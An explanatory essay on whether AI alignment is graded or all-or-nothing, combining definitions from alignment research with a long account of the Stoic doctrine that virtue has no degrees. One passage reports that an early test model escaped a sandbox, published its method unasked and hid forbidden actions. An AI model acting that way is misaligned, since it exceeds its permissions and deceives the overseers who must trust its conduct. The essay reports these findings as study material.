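# Can an AI system be partly aligned, or is alignment all or nothing?

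## What "aligned" means, and four questions inside the one

An AI system is aligned when what it is disposed to do fits well with some target that people hold it to, such as its developer's intentions or human values in general, and misaligned when the fit is bad. People who work on AI use the word in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Sometimes they treat alignment as an amount, so this year's model can have more of it than last year's. At other times they treat it as a condition that a system is either in or not in, which makes "partly aligned" sound about as odd as "partly married". Philosophers have disagreed for more than two thousand years about whether good character comes in degrees or is all or nothing.

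The word "disposed" in that definition refers to what a system would do, not only what it has done. A wine glass is fragile even while it sits in the cupboard, because it would break if someone dropped it. Similarly, a system may already be disposed to lie under a kind of pressure that nobody has yet put on it. So a clean record is evidence of alignment, and sometimes good evidence, but a misaligned system can have one too.

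The target matters just as much. In *Position*, a paper on the competing senses of the term, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) call alignment a "binary relation". "Binary" here means that the relation holds between two things, not that it is all or nothing. Some binary relations come in degrees, such as "near", since one town can be nearer than another. Nobody can say whether a system is aligned without first saying what is being judged and what it ought to agree with.

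The same system can be aligned by one standard and misaligned by another. Jha and colleagues point to recommender systems as an example. Suppose the software that picks the next video on a video site is superb at getting clicks, as its designers want. Suppose also that angry rumors get the most clicks, so the software serves many of them. It is then aligned with its designers' wishes but misaligned with social values like truthfulness and cohesion.

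In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) asks "aligned to what?" and repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of candidates: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. These can differ within a single request. Someone who asks for help writing a furious email to their boss has given an instruction, but it may be in their interest not to send the email.

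"More aligned" also needs a target, because a change that improves the fit with one target can worsen the fit with another. Jha and colleagues give the example of training that stops a model from making up facts. Anyone who wants a dependable tool will call that progress in alignment, but someone who worries about future systems seizing control may object that it makes the system more competent, and therefore more dangerous if its goals are bad.

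### The main definitions

The plainest definition, which Jha and colleagues call Task Reliability, is that an AI is aligned if it does what people want it to do. It is misaligned "insofar as" its outputs fall short of the most competent outputs possible "in at least one respect". "Insofar as" makes misalignment a matter of degree, since an output can fall short by a little or a lot. But "in at least one respect" means that any shortfall counts as some misalignment. So only a flawless system is not misaligned at all, though flawed systems can differ greatly in how misaligned they are.

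Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses a narrower notion called intent alignment. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he explained it as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". A system without this property is misaligned. An intent-aligned system can still fail in many ways. For example, an assistant who buys apples in the sincere but mistaken belief that the boss wants them is still trying to do what the boss wants. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that, under this definition, a system that merely happens to want the same things as its operator isn't intent aligned. It has to act on something like a hypothesis about what the operator wants.

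As Christiano states it, the definition classes a system as either aligned or not, but "trying" may be a matter of degree. People sometimes try half-heartedly, or try in the morning and slack off in the afternoon. They may also try to serve both their employer and themselves, and put themselves first when the two conflict. If AI systems can do anything similar, the definition gives a yes-or-no answer about a property that varies by degree, and someone has to decide where the "yes" begins.

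Carlsmith, a philosopher writing for the foundation Open Philanthropy, starts by defining misaligned behavior as behavior that the designers did not intend and that arises from a problem with the system's objectives. If an AI trader is trying to make money but loses it by misjudging a stock, it has made a mistake, but its behavior is not misaligned. Carlsmith compares this distinction to the difference between an employee who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the company.

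From there Carlsmith defines two standards:

- A system is *fully aligned* if it does not engage in misaligned behavior on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of the universe.
- A system is *practically aligned* if none of the inputs that actually reach it leads it into misaligned behavior.

Full alignment covers any input that physics allows, except direct tampering with the system's internals. Even a bridge in Indiana being hit by a nuclear bomb, a ten-kilometer asteroid and a bolt of lightning in the same millisecond counts. Tampering is excluded because a soldier's loyalty need not survive arbitrary brain surgery. Full alignment does not require the system to share its designer's whole outlook. A cleaning robot that shuts itself down or asks a person whenever something strange happens could qualify without having any political opinions.

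An example from Carlsmith shows how the two standards differ. An AI system runs the electrical grid for two towns, and a flaw in its objectives would make it send power to only one of them during a certain kind of storm. The system is not fully aligned, because such a storm is physically possible, but it is practically aligned if no such storm occurs while it is in use.

Let *M* be the set of inputs on which the system misbehaves in this way, *P* the set of physically possible inputs, and *R* the set it will really receive. The system is fully aligned if *M* and *P* share no members, and practically aligned if *M* and *R* share none. Every input in *R* is also in *P*, so a fully aligned system is always practically aligned, but the grid shows that a practically aligned system may not be fully aligned.

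A system fails either standard if it goes wrong on even one input in the relevant set. But *M* can be large or small. A system that goes wrong on one input in ten and one that goes wrong on one in ten million may both fall short of full alignment, though the second is closer to it. The size of *M* therefore gives even these seemingly all-or-nothing definitions a natural scale.

A system can also lose practical alignment without changing. Suppose a model misbehaves at random on one request in a million. Over ten requests, the chance that it misbehaves at all is about one in 100,000. If the same model handles ten million requests, the chance that it never misbehaves is about one in 22,000. Carlsmith says that practical alignment is what people ultimately care about, which seems right, but it depends partly on the world the system is used in.

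### How a language model gets its conduct

Most of the systems in this debate are language models, programs that produce text and, increasingly, take actions on computers. They are built on neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Nobody writes the rules that the network follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes, over an immense number of examples, until it performs better.

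The first stage is pre-training, in which developers train the model on billions or trillions of pieces of text and other material. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a "base model", which has learned a broad range of information but has not yet been trained specifically in how to treat the people who use it.

Most of that schooling happens in post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several techniques that developers combine. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on chosen examples of the work they want. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalize others. The rewards may be based on human judgments about which answers are better or on automatic checks of whether mathematics or code is correct. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing, and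 stop when the results meet their specifications.

For some models, the target is a written document. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes a "constitution" that describes how it wants them to behave. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published account of the model's tests, the company says it post-trained the model to behave in line with the values in that document. That establishes the target, at least for Anthropic's purposes, but not how close the model came to it.

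An evaluation is a test of a system's conduct that yields a score or a failure rate. Testers might give the model a fixed list of questions, have another program hold a long conversation with it, or set it a task on a computer and watch what it does. Very often a second model does the marking. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a paper on whether a bad narrow task can spoil a model's wider conduct, prints one such marking prompt. Under this prompt, the judge model reads a question and an answer and rates how well the answer fits "human values", from 0 for "totally misaligned" to 100 for "totally aligned". The judge sets aside clear refusals and stray computer code, but it must give everything else a number, even when it is unsure.

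A score like this rates a single answer, so it isn't a direct measure of how aligned the model is. The model's disposition covers all the answers it would give, including to questions nobody asked. The prompt also leaves "human values" undefined, so the judge model has to supply its own definition. And a scale from 0 to 100 produces a number in that range whatever it measures, so an intermediate score doesn't show that alignment comes in degrees. A judge could use the same scale to rate how married two people seem, even though they are either married or not.

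The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for a related problem, which is that test results before release often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice, because the tests don't capture the full complexity of real tasks. The report is discussing capabilities, but the same worry applies to conduct, and Anthropic ran into a case of it, described below.

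### Four questions and a bridge

"Does alignment come in degrees?" combines at least four questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to some and no to others. A road bridge illustrates this.

The strength of a bridge's steel varies continuously, but when a truck drives onto the bridge, it either holds or falls. Suppose the truck weighs 30 tonnes. Raising the bridge's capacity from 20 tonnes to 29 is a large improvement, but the bridge still falls. Raising it from 29 to 31 is a small improvement that saves the driver's life. Raising it from 31 to 50 makes no further difference to that driver.

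So the strength of the steel is a matter of degree, but under a given truck the bridge either holds or fails. Now suppose nobody knows which truck will come next, and any weight from 0 to 50 tonnes is equally likely. A bridge that can carry 30 tonnes will fail under 40% of trucks, and one that can carry 40 tonnes will fail under 20%. Every extra tonne of capacity lowers the risk, so safety is again a matter of degree, even though each crossing still ends in one of two ways. Whether stronger steel makes people safer therefore depends on which trucks cross as well as on the steel.

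An inspector can't see the strength of the steel directly, so they tap, measure and take samples to judge how confident to be that the bridge will carry 30 tonnes. A better instrument can raise that confidence from 60% to 95% without any change in the bridge.

Finally the county has to do something. It can open the road or close it. It can also put up a sign with a weight limit, or let only ambulances across, so decisions have some shades too, though usually fewer than the evidence behind them. These are the four questions, put in terms of AI:

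1. Is the *property* graded? Can one system's dispositions fit a target better than another's, when neither fits it perfectly?
2. Are the *consequences* graded? Does a slightly better fit bring slightly better results, or is there a cliff?
3. Is the *evidence* graded? Can tests make it more or less likely that a system is aligned, without settling the matter?
4. Is the *decision* graded? Must developers and users either trust a system or not, or can they trust it for some things?

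The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no. For example, steel varies in strength, but the bridge it supports either stands or falls. The bridge can also sag slightly or severely when a pin is missing, even though the pin itself is either there or not. People in the alignment debate often switch between these questions, though each needs a different argument. Someone who says "alignment has to be perfect" may be making a claim about what the word means, predicting that near misses will end in disaster, or refusing to deploy anything that falls short.

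A model can be better aligned than earlier models and still pose more risk. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released so far, by a significant margin, on essentially every dimension it could measure. It also thought the model likely posed "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released to date". The company explained this by comparing the model to a seasoned mountain guide. A careful guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does, because people hire the expert for harder climbs and the expert can take them to more dangerous places.

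A new model can fail less often on each task than the old one and still do more harm overall. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that it goes wrong a fifth as often, but people give it ten times as many tasks. It will then go wrong twice as often in total. If each failure also does more damage, because the model is more skilled and people watch it less closely, the harm grows further.

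The reverse error is to infer misalignment from a bad result. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000 at the request of researchers who wanted exactly that. If Transformers later contributed to some grave social harm, it would be strange to conclude that the system had been misaligned in 2000. Großmann argues that the target has to be fixed beforehand, because otherwise every failure can count as misalignment after the fact and the term becomes untestable.

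The same system card reports that earlier versions of Mythos Preview did some alarming things during internal testing and use. A tester told one version to try to break out of a sealed-off computer. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions took actions they seemed to recognize as forbidden and then tried to hide them. The final version appeared much improved, and Anthropic found no clear case of a cover-up in it. But the company admitted that its automated tests had not given a clear sense of how severe the problem could be, because they were poor at imitating long working sessions on networked computers. Scores on those tests could therefore have kept rising without providing much evidence about that danger.

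The decision had several steps. The company held a 24-hour review before it let staff use an early version widely. It later gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity, and urged them not to use it where a reckless action could do harm that would be hard to reverse. This resembles putting a weight limit on a bridge, though someone still had to say yes or no to each partner and each use.

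### Why the answer matters

The answer determines whether a better score means a safer system. If alignment has degrees and safety increases smoothly with them, each improvement makes the system somewhat safer, and a developer who keeps improving the scores is making progress. If alignment has degrees but safety depends on crossing a threshold, a model that goes from 80 to 90 may be no safer than before, and people may trust it more than they should. If alignment has no degrees, the score must be measuring something else, perhaps how much a misaligned system resembles an aligned one. These possibilities call for quite different behavior from developers, but scores could rise under all three.

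Developers mostly talk as if alignment had degrees. In the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic called it "our most aligned model to date" on an automated audit of its behavior, comparing it with earlier models without claiming that it was fully aligned. Many people who are hopeful about AI also think alignment doesn't have to be perfect for things to go well, since developers can correct each generation's faults before the next one comes.

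The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants AI development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem, accepts that alignment comes in degrees but doesn't find this reassuring. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it answers no but says partial alignment "is still likely to be catastrophic". Großmann takes the group's demand for a stop to mean that people can solve alignment once and for all, and thinks this is a mistake because targets shift and AI safety work never finishes. But the demand is fairly consistent with the view that alignment comes in degrees if we separate what alignment is from when to go ahead, since a system can be partly aligned and still fall below the threshold for going ahead.

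The strictest position is that alignment has no degrees, so a nearly aligned system is misaligned even if its scores are high and rising fast. Few people explicitly defend this view about AI, although yes-or-no definitions like Christiano's can sound like it. The Stoics of ancient Greece and Rome did defend such a view about people, holding that virtue has no degrees and that anyone short of perfect wisdom is a fool.

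## Why the Stoics said virtue has no degrees

Zeno of Citium founded the Stoic school in Athens around 300 BC, and Cleanthes and then Chrysippus led it after him. Nearly all their books are lost, so we have to reconstruct their argument from later writers, some of whom thought it was ridiculous. The fullest statement is in Cicero's *De Finibus* (1931 translation), a set of dialogues from 45 BC in which the Roman senator Cato defends Stoic ethics and Cicero then attacks it. Plutarch, in *De communibus notitiis adversus Stoicos*, accuses the Stoics of contradicting common sense. The biographer Diogenes Laertius is calmer, and in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 translation) he mostly lists what they believed.

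Siscoe (2020), in *Stoic Virtue*, divides the Stoic view into two claims, that only the perfectly virtuous are truly virtuous and that everyone is either virtuous or vicious. It follows that anyone short of perfection is vicious. The Stoics called the perfect person the sage and everybody else a fool, and they thought sages were extraordinarily rare. Siscoe quotes an ancient comparison of the sage to the Ethiopian phoenix, and Cicero's remark that mules give birth more often than sages appear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, not even the leaders of the school claimed to have the knowledge that makes a sage, so they counted themselves among the fools. Graver (2004), in *Stoics on the Differentiation of Character*, points out that on this view Achilles is technically a coward, and Aristides, whom the Athenians nicknamed "the Just", is technically unjust.

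A person could accept one of these claims without the other. The Peripatetics, who followed Aristotle, believed that someone who is improving is in a middle condition between virtue and vice. They could have agreed that only perfect people deserve the word "virtuous" and still put most of humanity in the middle, just as a person can be neither rich nor poor.

Even together, the two claims don't settle whether all fools are equally bad. Every marathon runner has either finished or not, but those who haven't are at different points on the course. The Stoics did think that all faults are equal, but they needed a further argument for it, and this part of their doctrine drew the most criticism.

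### The stick, the drowning man, the puppy and the road to Canopus

The Stoics liked to explain the doctrine with images, and the images make different points.

Diogenes Laertius reports that the Stoics answered the Peripatetics by saying that a person must be either just or unjust, as a stick must be either straight or crooked. A stick with any bend at all is not straight, so if virtue is like straightness, there is no middle condition and no one can have a bit of virtue. But crookedness does come in degrees, since a shepherd's crook is more crooked than a warped broom handle. Diogenes Laertius says the Stoics denied degrees of injustice as well as justice, and the comparison with the stick doesn't support their claim about injustice.

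The Stoics used the example of a drowning man to argue that being close to virtue doesn't help. In Plutarch's version, someone a cubit (about half a meter) below the surface of the sea drowns no less than someone five hundred fathoms (about 900 meters) down. A diver who swims up from the lower depth to the higher one has covered more than 99.9% of the distance to the surface and still can't breathe. The Stoics thought virtue was the only thing that makes a life go well, so they considered a person who has nearly reached it still entirely miserable.

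In Cicero's dialogue, Cato compares a person who is improving to a puppy, which is as blind just before it opens its eyes as it was at birth. The puppy's eyes develop behind closed lids for a couple of weeks, but it sees nothing until they open. The Stoics could therefore admit that people improve, while denying that an improving person has any share of virtue yet.

The Stoics held that all faults are equal, since anyone who commits one is off the path of right conduct, however far off. In Diogenes Laertius's version, they illustrated this with two travelers heading for Canopus, a town on the Egyptian coast. One is a hundred furlongs away (about twelve miles) and the other is one furlong away, but they are "equally not in Canopus". Yet the travelers stand for a person who commits "the greater sin" and one who commits "the less", which seems to concede that some sins are greater than others.

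In each case the Stoics chose a yes-or-no condition reached at the end of a gradual change, such as in depth or distance. These comparisons explain their belief but give no reason to accept it, and a critic can choose other comparisons, as Cicero did. The Stoics need a separate argument that virtue is like breathing air rather than like physical fitness, which comes in degrees.

### The argument from knowledge

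Their argument, pieced together from several ancient reports, goes roughly like this:

1. Virtue is knowledge of what is good, what is bad and what is neither.
2. Knowledge is a system of beliefs that fit together so well that no argument can shake any of them.
3. If the system contains a false belief, some argument can shake it.
4. So a person with even one false belief has no knowledge in this sense, and therefore has no virtue.

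The Stoic accounts of courage and emotion make the first premise more plausible. The Stoics held that courage is knowing what one should fear and what one should endure, and that the emotions that lead people astray are judgments. Diogenes Laertius gives the example of avarice, which Chrysippus took to be the supposition that money is a good. On this view, a greedy person acts on a mistaken belief, rather than having sound values that a strong appetite keeps overpowering.

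Gerson, in *Isa Ta Hamartemata*, an essay whose title is Greek for "all errors are equal", traces this view to Socrates. If the soul has only one source of action, which is reason, then nobody can act against what they see as best. Most people find this hard to accept because they have done things they believed they shouldn't, such as eating a second slice of cake. Some later Stoics apparently did too. Gerson says that the Middle Stoa, the school's second phase, adopted Plato's picture of a soul with several parts, and seems to have dropped the equality of faults as a result. This makes sense because a soul with parts can have one part in good order and another in bad. Hecato, another Stoic, went some way in the same direction by recognizing "non-intellectual" virtues, which don't need the mind's assent and which even bad people can have. *Vitae philosophorum* lists health and courage as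 examples.

The second premise sets a very high standard for knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the Stoic phrase "secure and unchangeable by reason" and connects it with Socrates' cross-examinations. If a clever opponent talks someone out of the correct belief that doing wrong is worse than suffering it, that person had a true belief but not knowledge. Refusing to listen wouldn't have made it knowledge, because a person who knows something understands what makes it true and can see what is wrong with any argument against it. That takes skill in logic and a grasp of how the belief connects with many others, including, for the Stoics, beliefs about how nature works.

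A fool can still get things right. A fool standing in a sunny field at noon, for example, grasps that it is day and can't be mistaken about it. Zeno called this kind of grasp *katalēpsis*, usually translated "cognition", and placed it between knowledge and ignorance. But a sage's cognition counts as knowledge, while a fool's counts as ignorance because a good enough sophist could argue the fool out of it. The skeptic Arcesilaus objected that the middle category was therefore empty. The Stoics kept it because they needed something from which knowledge could develop.

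The third premise is that one false belief puts the true ones at risk. Suppose a man named Lysis believes that he must never betray a friend, and also that pain is an evil. The Stoics thought the second belief was false, because only vice is bad and pain is merely something one has reason to avoid. For twenty years the two beliefs never conflict. Then a tyrant arrests Lysis and demands a friend's name, and the interrogator points out that a sensible person avoids great evils and that the rack is a great evil. Lysis now has to give something up, and it may well be the true belief. If he had known that pain is not an evil, the interrogator's argument would have failed. Cicero's Cato says something similar about courage, that anyone who counts death as an evil can't help fearing it.

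This step needs some revision, because false beliefs don't always conflict with a person's other beliefs. If a miser values only money and has adjusted all his other opinions to fit, an opponent will struggle to catch him in a contradiction, and he may be harder to argue with than Lysis. The Stoics could reply that nobody's beliefs are all false. They held that the starting points nature gives people are never corrupt, so even the miser believes some truth that an opponent can use against him. The argument depends on this bold claim about human nature.

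It also matters which false beliefs count as faults. Gerson says that a sage who sees Smith in the distance and takes him for Jones has committed no fault, because he had good reason for the belief. But Diogenes Laertius reports that the sage never assents to anything false and is "infallible". The Stanford Encyclopedia's account fits better with Diogenes Laertius, since it says the sage withholds assent from every impression that could be wrong. The argument is more plausible on Gerson's version, though, because it's easy to see how a mistake about pain could destroy a person's loyalty, but not how a mistake about Jones could.

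The same reasoning explains why the Stoics thought that nobody could have one virtue without having them all. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a just person who lacked courage or self-control might give in to a threat or a bribe, and so wouldn't really be just. Chrysippus treated the four main virtues as four sciences, each with its own theorems but also using those of the other three. On his view, nobody could complete one science while the others were incomplete.

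Even if all of this is right, it doesn't show that virtue has no degrees. Graver compares coherence to pregnancy, since a set of beliefs either is coherent or isn't. That is true of perfect coherence, but a person with a hundred beliefs has 4,950 pairs of them, and it surely makes a difference whether one pair clashes or five hundred do. Similarly, being unshakable is the highest degree of firmness, and people can fall short of it by different amounts. Someone who holds their ground against ninety-nine arguments in a hundred is much firmer than someone who gives in half the time, though neither is unshakable.

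The argument does give the Stoics a reason to care about the top of the scale. A sage will not betray a friend, whoever asks and however they ask, but anyone else, even someone excellent, might do it in response to the right argument or threat. Lysis behaved perfectly for twenty years, and his friends had no way to tell him from a sage.

### States that can be tightened and states that can't

The best explanation of the Stoics' technical terms comes from Simplicius, a late ancient commentator on Aristotle, in a passage that Graver translates. A *hexis* is a state that one can tighten or relax like a string, so it has degrees. A *diathesis* is a state that one can't tighten or relax. A skill is a *hexis*, because one doctor can be more skilled than another. A virtue is a *diathesis*, and so is the straightness of a stick.

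Whether a state comes in degrees is separate from whether it is stable. Simplicius warns against assuming that a *diathesis*, a state without degrees, must last. A stick's straightness is a *diathesis*, even though anyone can bend the stick over their knee in a second. Skills are hard to lose, but they are *hexeis*, which do come in degrees. Vice has no degrees either, according to the Stoics, but if people couldn't lose it, nobody could ever become good. The Stoics disagreed about whether virtue can be lost. Diogenes Laertius says that Chrysippus thought a sage could lose it through drunkenness or melancholy, while Cleanthes thought a sage never could.

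(*Hexis* has a confusing second use. It can also mean a state of any kind, so that a *diathesis* counts as a sort of *hexis*. Graver deals with this by calling the states that have degrees "mere conditions".)

The distinction also gives the Stoics an answer to a common complaint. Siscoe quotes the modern philosophers Julia Annas, who says that the Stoic view leaves no difference between mediocre people and horrendous ones, and Lawrence Becker, who says that it makes serial killers and mild-mannered reporters equally vicious. But two sticks that aren't straight can still differ in length or hardness. In the same way, fools who all lack virtue can differ in plenty of other traits, many of which come in degrees.

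An ancient list that Graver translates includes tendencies to envy and to grief, along with what the Stoics called "sicknesses" of the mind. A sickness is an ingrained belief that something not worth choosing is extremely worth choosing. One fool may be badly sick about money while another hardly cares about it. Sages vary too, and one may be fond of music and another of horses. Graver compares the fools to the sea floor, which has hills and valleys although all of it is under water.

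This is a good reply to the charge that the Stoics couldn't tell people apart, since they had quite a rich vocabulary for doing so. But it doesn't fully answer Becker. People who say that a murderer is worse than a reporter mean that the murderer is morally worse, not just more irascible, and the Stoics said that the two are morally equal.

### Why all faults are equal

Diogenes Laertius records the short version of the argument and attributes the conclusion to Zeno, Persaeus and Chrysippus. No truth is truer than another, so no falsehood is more false than another. In the same way, no deceit is more a deceit than another, and no sin is more a sin than another.

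The longer version of the argument builds on the Stoic view that virtue is knowledge. An act is right only if it comes from a mind in perfect order, and otherwise it is a fault. A mind is either in perfect order or it isn't, so every fault is wrong for the same reason.

An odd consequence of this is that a fool who does exactly what a sage would do has still committed a fault. Gerson gives the case of someone who weighs their civic duty against their private wishes and decides, this time, for duty. The sage would have performed the same duty, but wouldn't have treated the good of the city and their own good as two separate things to weigh. The fool has therefore reasoned badly and only happened to choose the same act.

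Gerson defends the doctrine with an example from arithmetic. A pupil who says that 2 + 2 = 5 and a pupil who says that it equals 6 have given equally false answers. Five is closer to four, but that doesn't make it a truer answer. The pupil who said six might even understand arithmetic better and have made a slip. Gerson adds that equal faults needn't bring equal punishments. If punishment is meant to reform people, a hardened liar may need more of it than a murderer whose vice is less ingrained.

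The example of a sum works well for truth, but people don't judge conduct only by whether it is perfectly right. If an engineer's figure for the load on a bridge is 1% off, it is strictly false, but the engineer can still build the bridge. A figure that is 50% off may kill someone. So two answers can be equally false without being equally bad to rely on. The Stoics would have to show that conduct should be judged like an exam in which only correct answers earn marks.

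If all faults are equal, then right acts should be too, and the Stoics agreed that all goods are equal. Plutarch ridiculed this view because it implies that bearing a wasp sting bravely is as fine as dying bravely for one's country, yet Chrysippus himself wrote that it would be absurd to boast about putting up with a wasp sting. Plutarch also reports their view that a person who is wise for a minute is no less happy than one who is wise for a lifetime, and points out that they contradicted it by saying wisdom would be worthless to somebody about to fall off a cliff.

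Some Stoics denied that all faults are equal. Diogenes Laertius names Heraclides of Tarsus and Athenodorus among them.

### Cicero's objections

In the fourth book of the dialogue, Cicero answers Cato in his own voice. His broadest objection is that the Stoics reason correctly from their premises but reach plainly false conclusions, so at least one premise must be false. Cato has already admitted that the doctrine "seems paradoxical", but holds that its conclusions must be true because its premises are. The two agree that the conclusions follow from the premises, and disagree about which are more certain. Cicero argues that everybody can see that some vices are worse than others, whereas it's unclear whether the highest good admits of degrees. That seems right, but it counts only against the claim that all faults are equal. It's much less obvious that ordinary decent people have virtue in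 the full sense.

Cicero then argues that becoming virtuous is unlike the cases of the drowning man and the puppy, who can make a lot of progress without any relief until the very end. He compares it to recovering from dim eyesight or poor health, where someone takes a remedy and gets a little better every day. Plutarch similarly compares improving people to swimmers who are near the harbor. By assuming that virtue is like air, the Stoics have assumed what they were supposed to prove. They also end up saying that Plato, if he wasn't a sage, was as blind as Phalaris, a Sicilian tyrant said to have roasted people alive inside a bronze bull.

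The Stoics' best answer is that their images only illustrate a conclusion they had reached by argument. Zeno held that happiness is living in agreement with oneself, and that people who live in conflict are unhappy. Plato would still be in conflict if he had one false belief left. But Cicero is right on this point, because conflicts can be mild or severe, like poor eyesight, and nothing in Zeno's account of happiness implies that a person with one small conflict is as wretched as a person with hundreds.

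Cicero also reports a Stoic argument that vice, like virtue, has no degrees. The argument is that if a skill can increase, so can its opposite, and since virtue can't increase, vice can't either. Cicero complains that this uses something doubtful to overturn something certain. A simpler problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow. If rain makes the street wet and it isn't raining, it doesn't follow that the street is dry. The Stoics' own example of a stick is a counterexample, since straightness has no degrees but crookedness does.

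Cicero's neatest objection concerns the word "equally". The Stoics said that if none of a number of lyres is in tune, they are all equally out of tune. Cicero replies that "out of tune" is equally true of all of them, but it doesn't follow that they are out of tune by the same amount. The road to Canopus involves the same ambiguity. Both travelers are "equally not in Canopus" in that neither is there, but they aren't equally far away, since one has only a furlong to go. A Stoic can insist on the first sense, as Gerson does with the sum, but then the doctrine is trivial, because it means only that every fault is a fault.

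The Stoics had a stronger example, in which a captain who sinks a ship through bad steering has steered equally badly whether the cargo was straw or gold. Likewise, they said, a person who beats someone without cause commits the same fault whether the victim is a slave or their own father. Cicero answers that cargo is irrelevant to seamanship, but that in conduct it matters greatly whom one hurts. He adds that even at sea, negligence is worse with gold on board, because a prudent captain takes more care of it.

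Many people today would partly agree with the Stoics. If two drivers are equally drunk and only one of them hits a child, they might say that both did equally wrong and one was unlucky. Cicero's Cato supports this with the example of a person throwing a spear, who should do everything they can to aim straight, though whether the spear hits the mark is a further matter. If faults lie in the aiming, then a pilot who wrecks a ship is equally at fault whatever it was carrying. This is a strong reason for separating how bad an act is from how much harm it does. But it makes two faults equal only when the aim was equally poor, so it doesn't show that a careless driver is as much at fault as one who runs somebody over on purpose.

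The Stoics also argued that every fault shows weakness and instability, and that all fools are equally weak and unstable. Cicero fairly objects that nobody has granted the second claim. He asks whether Lucius Tubulus, a notoriously corrupt judge, was exactly as weak and unstable as Publius Scaevola, who brought in the bill to condemn him.

According to Cicero, Zeno had already partly conceded this kind of objection. Zeno allowed that some faults are endurable and others unpardonable, because some break more duties than others. A man who beats his father breaks several duties at once, such as gratitude and respect for parents. Every breach can then be equal, even though some acts involve more breaches than others. But we can still rank people by how many breaches they commit, so wrongdoing has degrees after all.

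The Stoics' behavior suggests that they ranked people. Plutarch points out that they refused to speak to some fools but trusted others with their money and married their daughters to them. The Stoics could explain this because they divided things that are neither good nor bad into those worth preferring and those worth rejecting. Health and wealth are "preferred", and Diogenes Laertius also lists moral improvement, as something people have reason to prefer for its own sake. So a Stoic father could sensibly want a son-in-law who was still a fool but was improving.

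Cicero thinks "preferred" is just a new word for "good". That's a little unfair, because the Stoics said that no amount of preferred things adds up to any amount of good. But in practice Cicero and the Stoics would make the same choices, such as whom to accept as a son-in-law or trust with their money.

Zeno also accepted that Plato and the tyrant Dionysius were not in the same position, even if neither was wise. He thought Dionysius would have been better off dead because he had no hope of becoming wise, while Plato had reason to go on living because he did have hope. The Stoics called someone who is moving toward wisdom but isn't yet wise a *prokoptōn*, or progressor, and they had to explain to their critics what such a person is making progress in.

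## The progressor, who improves and is still a fool

The Stoics thought that a progressor gets better at choosing, and that the process begins at birth. In Cicero's dialogue, Cato divides it into five stages:

1. A newborn tries to keep itself alive and whole.
2. It holds on to whatever suits its nature, such as food and warmth, and pushes away the opposite.
3. The growing person starts to choose between such things according to what it is appropriate to do.
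4. Choosing in this way becomes a fixed habit.
5. The choices become fully rational and in harmony with nature.

The person has nothing the Stoics call good until the fifth stage. Cato compares the change to being introduced to someone by a friend and sometimes ending up caring more about the new acquaintance than about the friend. Similarly, a person starts out caring about health and safety, then sees a harmony in well-ordered conduct and comes to value that harmony more. Cato adds that goodness differs from these earlier things in kind, not in amount, just as honey has its own sort of sweetness. Making more sensible choices therefore doesn't add up to virtue.

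An observer might not notice the last step to wisdom. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoicism* (1998), people who become wise go on doing outwardly the same things they did out of habit, and only their understanding changes. Seregin (2022), in *Intentionalism and Deontology in the Early Stoic Ethics*, quotes an ancient illustration: anyone can take care of their parents, but only a sage does it from wisdom, just as a layman can heal someone but only a doctor can do it with medical skill.

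In a passage that the anthologist Stobaeus preserved, Chrysippus describes someone who has made as much progress as possible without becoming a sage. This person performs every appropriate act, yet Chrysippus says they won't be happy until those acts acquire a certain firmness. The Stoics thought that virtue was enough for happiness, so in their view someone who never does the wrong thing can still lack virtue.

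The firmness that the progressor lacks can't just be habit, because a fixed habit comes at Cato's fourth stage, before virtue. Someone who refuses bribes only out of habit may still give in to a clever argument, just as Lysis might have given up his friend after twenty years of loyalty.

### Seneca's three classes

The Roman philosopher Seneca gave a more encouraging account about three centuries after the school began. In *On the Diseases of the Soul*, a letter to his friend Lucilius, he imagines Lucilius asking whether there is a sheer drop immediately below wisdom. Seneca thinks there isn't, and says that a person who is making progress "is still numbered with the fools" but is a long way from the rest of them. He divides progressors into three classes, following a scheme he credits to "certain philosophers". Van Buskirk and Bailly, in *Seneca Epistula LXXV*, a commentary on the Latin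 text, take these to be other Stoics.

People in the highest class have given up all their passions and vices. They can't slip back, but they don't know this because they haven't tested their good qualities. Seneca calls them "ignorant of their knowledge". People in the middle class have also given up their passions and the worst evils of the mind, but can still relapse. Those in the lowest class have escaped many great vices, but not all. One may be free of greed but still get angry, or despise death but be terrified of pain.

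The highest and middle classes might behave identically for years. They differ in whether they could relapse, which is a fact about their dispositions, not their past behavior.

Seneca also reports a disagreement about the highest class. Some philosophers said that its members had escaped the "diseases" of the mind but not its passions. A passion is a sudden, violent impulse, while a disease is a hardened vice, such as greed or ambition. Seneca compares a passion to a single cold, which causes a cough, and a disease to constant colds, which he thought caused consumption. On this view, even the best progressors are still in danger, because only someone who has got rid of evil entirely is safe.

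Stoics disagreed about whether anyone short of a sage could be secure. On Seneca's first description, the highest class already has much of the firmness that Chrysippus said was missing, and lacks only the confidence that comes from testing it. According to the other philosophers, nobody is secure before becoming a sage. A Stoic could hold either view and still deny that virtue has degrees.

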